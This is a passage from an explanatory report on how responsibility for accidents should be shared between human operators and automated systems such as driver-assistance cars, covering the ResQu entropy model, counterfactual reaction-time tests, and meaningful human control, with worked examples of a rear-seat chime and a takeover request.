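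A fire department shouldn't assume that its staff will feel relieved of responsibility once the ambulance drives itself. One respondent would refuse to turn on automated driving if the driver could then be blamed for a crash. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms for emergency services, argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest operator unless the organisation sets out in advance who is responsible for what.

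### Guilt without fault

Operators may also blame themselves when nobody else does. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander doesn't feel, and people would think it odd if he felt nothing. The feeling is not evidence that he did anything wrong.

In more serious cases, a person may suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress at having done, or failed to prevent, something that violates their moral beliefs. Devitt (2022) argues that this could happen to soldiers who use AI systems to help choose targets. A soldier may have little real chance to question the system's assessment but still feel responsible for the civilians harmed. Others may protect themselves by becoming detached, which would make them worse at noticing the system's mistakes. *Radiologist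 burnout* raises a similar concern about radiologists who let an AI read scans on its own, knowing it will sometimes miss a disease.

These are arguments about what is likely to happen, and neither work measured how often operators feel this way. But the risk is a good reason not to keep a person supervising just for appearances. Even if a manufacturer agrees in advance to pay for every crash, an ambulance crew that formally supervises a vehicle it has no time to watch may still feel that it should have prevented a crash.

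## Tests of whether responsibility matches control

Experiments on blame measure how much control people believe someone had over an accident, and those beliefs can be wrong. Judging responsibility fairly requires a separate check of how much control the person actually had. Engineers, accident investigators and philosophers have developed different checks, which can produce opposite results for the same event.

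### How the ResQu model works

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the engineers Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University propose a way to calculate a person's contribution. The model measures causal responsibility, which they treat as a condition for blame, not blame itself.

It uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is before it happens. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. An event that happens 99 times in 100 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because anyone who predicts it will nearly always be right. Entropy is calculated by multiplying the probability *p* of each possible outcome by −log₂ *p* and adding the results.

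Suppose a system either gives an alert or stays silent, and a person then acts or doesn't. The person's share of the causal responsibility is:

human share = uncertainty about the action once the system's output is known ÷ total uncertainty about the action

In symbols, the share is H(X|Y) / H(X), where X is the person's action and Y is the system's output. The share is zero if the action can always be predicted from the output, and 100 percent if the output gives no information about the action.

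The table works through two examples.

| | Frequent alerts | Rare alerts |
|---|---|---|
| How often the system gives an alert | 50% | 1% |
| How often the person acts after an alert | 90% | 90% |
| How often the person acts without one | 10% | Never |
| How often the person acts overall | 50% | 0.9% |
| Total uncertainty about the action | 1 bit | 0.0741 bits |
| Uncertainty left once the output is known | 0.469 bits | 0.0047 bits |
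| Human share | 47% | 6% |

With frequent alerts, the person goes against the system one time in ten whatever it indicates, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about what the person will do. With rare alerts, the same uncertainty arises only on the 1 percent of occasions when the system gives an alert. On the other 99 percent, the system is silent and the person predictably does nothing.

Both people follow nine alerts out of ten, but the person with rare alerts never acts without an alert. A low share can therefore show that someone is a supervisor in name only. If an employer says a worker oversees a machine but the worker's share is 1 percent, the machine makes nearly all the decisions in practice.

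Douer and Meyer also calculated the share of responsibility that a rational person would have. Their example was a weapon whose software classifies objects as targets or non-targets, while an operator makes the final decision. When the software was more than twice as good as the operator at telling them apart, the operator's share fell below 20 percent, because a rational operator would mostly follow the software. They concluded that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". If the same is true of cars, a supervising driver will contribute less and less as the automation improves, even if the law still treats the driver as fully in charge.

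### Tests on students and in a cheese factory

Douer and Meyer tested the model on 60 students in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). The students played quality inspectors and sorted rectangles on a screen. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could always be right. The overlap was large for half of the students, which made their task hard. An automatic aid showed its classification as a red or green square. Every student worked with a poor aid, which classified 69 percent of items correctly, and a good one, which classified 87 percent correctly.

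| Student's task | Aid | Share of a rational person | Students' average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Good | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted the pattern well, except that it was far off for students who had the hard task and the good aid. They should have followed the aid almost every time, but they overrated their own judgment and did worse than the aid would have done alone. A large human share can therefore mean that the person is making the results worse. The students' sense of responsibility roughly followed their actual share, and they felt less responsible when the aid was good.

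These results are a weak guide to watching tasks, because 40 percent of the items were defective and each session was short. But one of the model's predictions is relevant to back-seat alerts. If the good aid became so cautious that it showed red for 65 percent of the intact items, a rational person with the hard task would have a share of 73 percent instead of 12, because a red square would be much weaker evidence of a defect. A parent whose car chimes on most days is in a similar position, because an alert that is nearly always needless leaves most of the deciding to the person who hears it.

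*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor signals that a tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports a full tank as empty. The factory gets about 144 alerts a day, so roughly one in 4,000 is false.

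An operator who doubts an alert can leave the control room and look inside the tank. This takes 15 minutes and costs the factory 750 shekels in lost production if the tank is empty. Flushing a full tank costs about 5,040 shekels. The operators estimated that they could guess a tank's state correctly 90 percent of the time, but even when an operator suspects a false alert, the tank is empty in 99.8 percent of cases. The expected cost of checking is then about 748 shekels, compared with 11 shekels for flushing. A rational operator would act on every alert, so the calculated human share of responsibility is zero.

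The researchers then described to five people at the factory an accident in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought the operator in the story had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the chief financial officer and the quality assurance manager held the operator fully responsible. In another story, the operator left to check a tank, found that the alert was correct, and cost the factory 750 shekels. Three of the five still held the operator responsible for the loss, so an operator at this factory could be blamed for checking an alert as well as for obeying one.

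Five opinions are only anecdotal, as Douer and colleagues say. The managers also had a better argument than the zero suggests. In the story about the ruined milk, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank normally lasts four hours. The managers thought the operator should have called the supervisor, an option the calculation left out. Calling about all 144 alerts a day would be absurd, but calling about a tank the operator knew had recently been filled would be sensible. A screen showing when each tank was last filled would have given the operator that information, and the factory was better placed to provide one.

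### What the human share leaves out

A person who ignores the system and acts at random has a share of 100 percent, because the system's output doesn't help predict what they will do. The measure can't distinguish this person from an expert with good independent information. The measure is also undefined for someone who always does the same thing, because the total uncertainty is then zero and the formula divides zero by zero. It therefore can't score a parent who checks the back seat after every trip or one who never does.

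The measure also leaves out any duty to check. The safety operator in the Tempe crash was there to act when the car gave no signal. An operator who never acts without a signal would score close to zero, so using the score to measure blame would excuse the neglect that the job was meant to prevent.

The result can also depend on how the analyst divides up time. In the example with rare alerts, suppose each occasion is one minute of driving and every trip lasts 100 minutes, with exactly one alert. The human share is 6 percent if the analyst counts by the minute. The same driving gives a human share of 100 percent if the analyst counts by the trip, because every trip has an alert and only the driver's response varies.

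Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the model ignores timing and assumes that people and systems behave consistently. An operator who must approve each action therefore gets the same share of responsibility as one who can only cancel it. This omission is serious on a motorway, where an operator may have only two seconds to cancel.

Comparing a person's actual share with the share a rational person would have in the same job would answer some of these objections. If a rational supervisor would have a share of 40 percent and the actual supervisor has 5 percent, the supervisor is probably neglecting the job. If a rational supervisor would also have 5 percent, the job lets a person contribute very little, and blaming the supervisor for a typical failure would be unfair. Someone acting at random would also stand out, because their share would be far above the rational one.

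### Scoring a single decision

An average over many occasions can't show what someone should have done on one of them. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), Douer and Meyer added two measures for single events. One estimates what share of the information behind a decision came from the person rather than the system. The other estimates how reasonable the decision was, given that information.

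In their example, a system flags an item as dangerous. The chance that the item is dangerous is 72 percent based on the flag alone, 1 percent based on the person's own observation alone, and 8 percent when the two are combined correctly. The person dismisses the flag, and the item turns out to be dangerous. By their formulas, 79 percent of the information came from the person, and the decision was entirely reasonable despite its bad result.

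This calculation helps correct for hindsight. The jurors who sided against radiologists for missing what an AI had caught might have judged some of those radiologists differently if they had seen it. But the reasonableness score depends on the units used. It is based on the difference in expected value between the chosen action and the best one, so an action that was worse by 10 cents scores about 90 percent when the analyst counts in dollars and almost zero when the analyst counts in cents. The score is reliable only when the analyst can justify the scale.

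### Could an attentive, ordinary person have prevented it?

Accident investigators can test this more directly by asking whether an attentive, ordinary person in the same position could have seen the danger and acted in time. To answer this counterfactual question, they have to establish when the danger became visible or the system gave a signal, the last moment a response would have worked, and how long people need to respond. For the Tempe crash, the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

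Without a check of how much control a driver had, people may blame a driver who had no real chance to prevent a crash. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that people blamed drivers for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably avoid.

The response times should come from people doing the same job, because someone who is already steering can correct a drift sooner than someone who first has to take hold of the wheel. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study meant for use in court cases, put 32 people in a partly automated car that reached its limits in a bend. Their steering reactions took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds, including the time to put their hands on the wheel, and all 32 crossed into the oncoming lane.

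A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If it drifts sideways at 0.8 metres per second, it leaves the lane after about 1.1 seconds, before even the fastest of those reactions. Since all 32 drivers failed to stay in their lane, probably no more than about 9 percent of similar drivers would have succeeded. A court that blamed a driver for leaving the lane would be demanding something that very few drivers can do.

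The same study tested phantom braking, in which the car brakes for a hazard that isn't there. Drivers could override the braking by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 did not. Half the participants had received an explanation of the system like the one in real owners' manuals. A manufacturer that cites an override in its defense should therefore have to show that ordinary drivers manage to use it.

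The words "attentive" and "ordinary" can set different standards, because ordinary people who supervise a machine for an hour often aren't looking at the road. Investigators who ask what a fully attentive person would have done tend to blame anyone who had a few seconds to react. If they ask what most people in that job would have done, they may excuse a lapse that the person could have avoided. It makes sense to ask both questions, because a lapse that most people would share usually reflects the design of the job.

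Some researchers have expressed this kind of reasoning mathematically. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) rates how blameworthy an action is by comparing it with an alternative and accounting for what each party knew. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) bases its measure on how much one party reduces the actions available to another. Such a measure could capture what is wrong with handing a driver control one second before a crash, when hardly any useful action is left.

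### Meaningful human control

The human share and the counterfactual test focus on the user, while the idea of meaningful human control also covers the people who design and deploy a system. The idea comes from debates about autonomous weapons, in which governments and campaigners agreed that humans should keep such control but had no detailed theory of what it was. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

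Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter for them, so its behaviour would change accordingly if either were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A door-logic reminder has the same weakness, because it responds to the door and not to the child.

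Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, so there is a responsibility gap.

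The San Antonio crash came close to this, because the manual didn't tell the driver that at motorway speed Ford's cruise control might not slow for a stopped car. Whether the tracing condition failed depends on whether anyone at Ford who knew about the limit also recognised that Ford might have to answer for it.

Tracing also covers people who lose control through an earlier choice, such as driving after drinking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to include a duty to check, which the ResQu model lacks. Users should find out beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to, and designers should make this reasonably easy to find out. A driver who never learned what a takeover request sounds like has neglected this duty. If a manual leaves out the effect of a fuel stop, the manufacturer has made the check too hard, so an owner who doesn't know about the effect hasn't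 neglected the duty.

The tracking and tracing conditions are demanding in some ways but have weaknesses. Tracking doesn't specify whose reasons count when a driver wants to go faster and a pedestrian wants to cross. Tracing requires only one suitable person, so a well-informed engineer could satisfy it while the driver took all the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system can meet both conditions and still be used for something terrible.

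### Attempts to measure meaningful control

Philosophical conditions are hard to apply in a test laboratory, so *Meaningful human control* (2021) was written to describe properties that engineers could design for. One is that people have enough ability and authority to control the outcome. Another is that each of the system's actions is linked to a human who knows they are responsible.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tried to measure some of these properties in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Twenty-four people repeatedly overtook slower traffic in a car that controlled its own speed and helped to steer. On every automated trip, the car failed without warning to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision. In one mode, the driver and the car steered together; the driver felt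 the car's force on the wheel, and the car sensed the driver's. In the other, the car steered alone until the driver applied enough force to take over. After each trip, the drivers rated how much control they had, how responsible they felt, and how well they and the car understood each other.

As the researchers predicted, drivers reacted faster when they shared the steering with the car, and they were less likely to feel that the car understood them when they and the car pulled the wheel in opposite directions. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, slower reactions were associated with feeling more in control.

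The study was small and its participants were 23 to 36 years old, so George and colleagues present the results as preliminary. They had told the drivers to expect mistakes, and each trip lasted less than two minutes, so the experiment didn't test whether people can keep watch for long. A link between two measurements also doesn't show that one caused the other. But the link is a good reason not to accept a user's feeling of control as proof of control. A manufacturer could make drivers feel in charge with a pleasant steering wheel while leaving them too slow to prevent a crash.

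Others have concentrated on tracking. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) applied the idea to Tesla users and distinguished several levels of reasons, from obeying traffic rules to changing lanes smoothly. *CARE Drive* (2026) offers a way to evaluate whether AI models that interpret images and text respond to human reasons when making driving decisions. Tests of this kind could change one fact at a time, such as whether a cyclist is present, and check whether the car's decision changes as it should. This would also expose a system that relied on irrelevant details in the scene.

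### What records the tests need

| Test | Records of the event | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human share (ResQu) | The system's output and the person's response | The same records for many ordinary occasions |
| Counterfactual test | Who was in control, what the system signalled, what the person did, and when the danger was visible | Response times of ordinary people doing the same job |
| Meaningful human control | What the system detected and how it responded | Design documents, tests under varied conditions, and what the company told and taught users |

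For any car that can drive itself or share the driving, the most important record is a log of whether the driver or the car was in control at each moment. It should show each change of control and what caused it, such as a button press, a turn of the wheel or a fault. It should also store the mode the car displayed, because a driver can act only on what the display shows.

The log should also record every signal to the user, with its time and form. "Warning issued" is too vague, since a small icon and a loud alarm give very different grounds for blame. The log should include important moments when the system gave no signal, such as when Uber's software began its one-second delay without alerting the operator. All entries need to use the same clock, because an error of one second could reverse the result of the counterfactual test.

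For a rear-seat reminder, a court would need to know whether the reminder was on, whether it sounded, what had armed or disarmed it, and whether anyone opened a rear door afterwards. Recording this would take very little storage, since 200 alerts a year at 50 bytes each would fill only 10 kilobytes.

Crash recorders that keep only the last 30 seconds can provide much of the data needed for the counterfactual test, but they are nearly useless for calculating a human share, which also requires records of ordinary trips. Keeping those records for every driver would intrude on privacy, especially if they included video of the driver's face. A manufacturer could reduce the intrusion by storing only alerts and responses and by combining data from many drivers. After a crash, the driver and the victims should be able to obtain the same records as the manufacturer. Otherwise the manufacturer can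 choose which test to apply and which evidence to show.

### One chime and one takeover request

Suppose a mother drives to work with her baby asleep in the back, believing she has already stopped at day care. The door-logic chime sounds when she switches off the engine, but she walks away. A passer-by finds the baby ill from the heat. Her car chimes after half of her trips. On average, she looks in the back after 30 percent of trips with a chime and 20 percent of trips without one.

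Suppose a man is reading on his phone in a car with conditional automation. The motorway section is about to end, and the car signals him to take over. He notices and understands the request but decides to finish a message. The car waits for the full ten seconds that the UN rule requires, then slows to a stop in its lane, where a lorry hits it. The car makes such a request in one minute out of every 100. He normally responds to 98 percent of these requests and never takes over unprompted.

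| Test | Mother and chime | Man and takeover request |
|---|---|---|
| Human share (ResQu) | 99% | 2%, counted by the minute |
| Could an attentive person have prevented it? | Yes, by looking | Yes, by taking over |
| Would most ordinary people have prevented it? | Doubtful | Very likely |
| Tracking | Fails, because the chime responds to the door | Mostly met, if the car made the request early enough |
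| Tracing | Depends on what she and the manufacturer understood | Met, if he knew what the request required |

The ResQu model assigns the mother nearly all of the causal responsibility because the chime hardly affects what she does. It assigns the man almost none because he normally follows the car's prompts. These results describe their habits accurately but are the wrong way round as a guide to blame. He knew what he had to do and chose to wait, while she had forgotten that the baby was there.

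Douer and Meyer's reasonableness score does better. The man would score close to zero because ignoring a takeover request was clearly a bad decision given the information he had. The mother would score much higher because she was almost certain that the seat was empty. But her score would be based on that mistaken belief, so it wouldn't measure whether she should have done more beforehand to guard against forgetting.

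The counterfactual test distinguishes the two cases more convincingly, as long as investigators ask what ordinary people would have done as well as attentive ones. An attentive person would have prevented either accident. Most people would probably have answered the takeover request, but many would have ignored a chime they hear on half their trips. The mother's case depends on how often ordinary owners look back after the chime. If nine in ten do, her failure to look counts heavily against her, but if only three in ten do, it is better evidence that the reminder is ineffective than that she was unusually careless.

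The meaningful human control test raises questions about the manufacturers that the other tests miss. Even if the mother deserves some blame, the tracking failure is a reason to ask why the manufacturer chose a signal that carried so little information. The man's car clearly showed him what he had to do and waited for him to respond. His manufacturer would have more to answer for if the car had detected the approaching end of the motorway section several minutes earlier but delayed its request until the last ten seconds.
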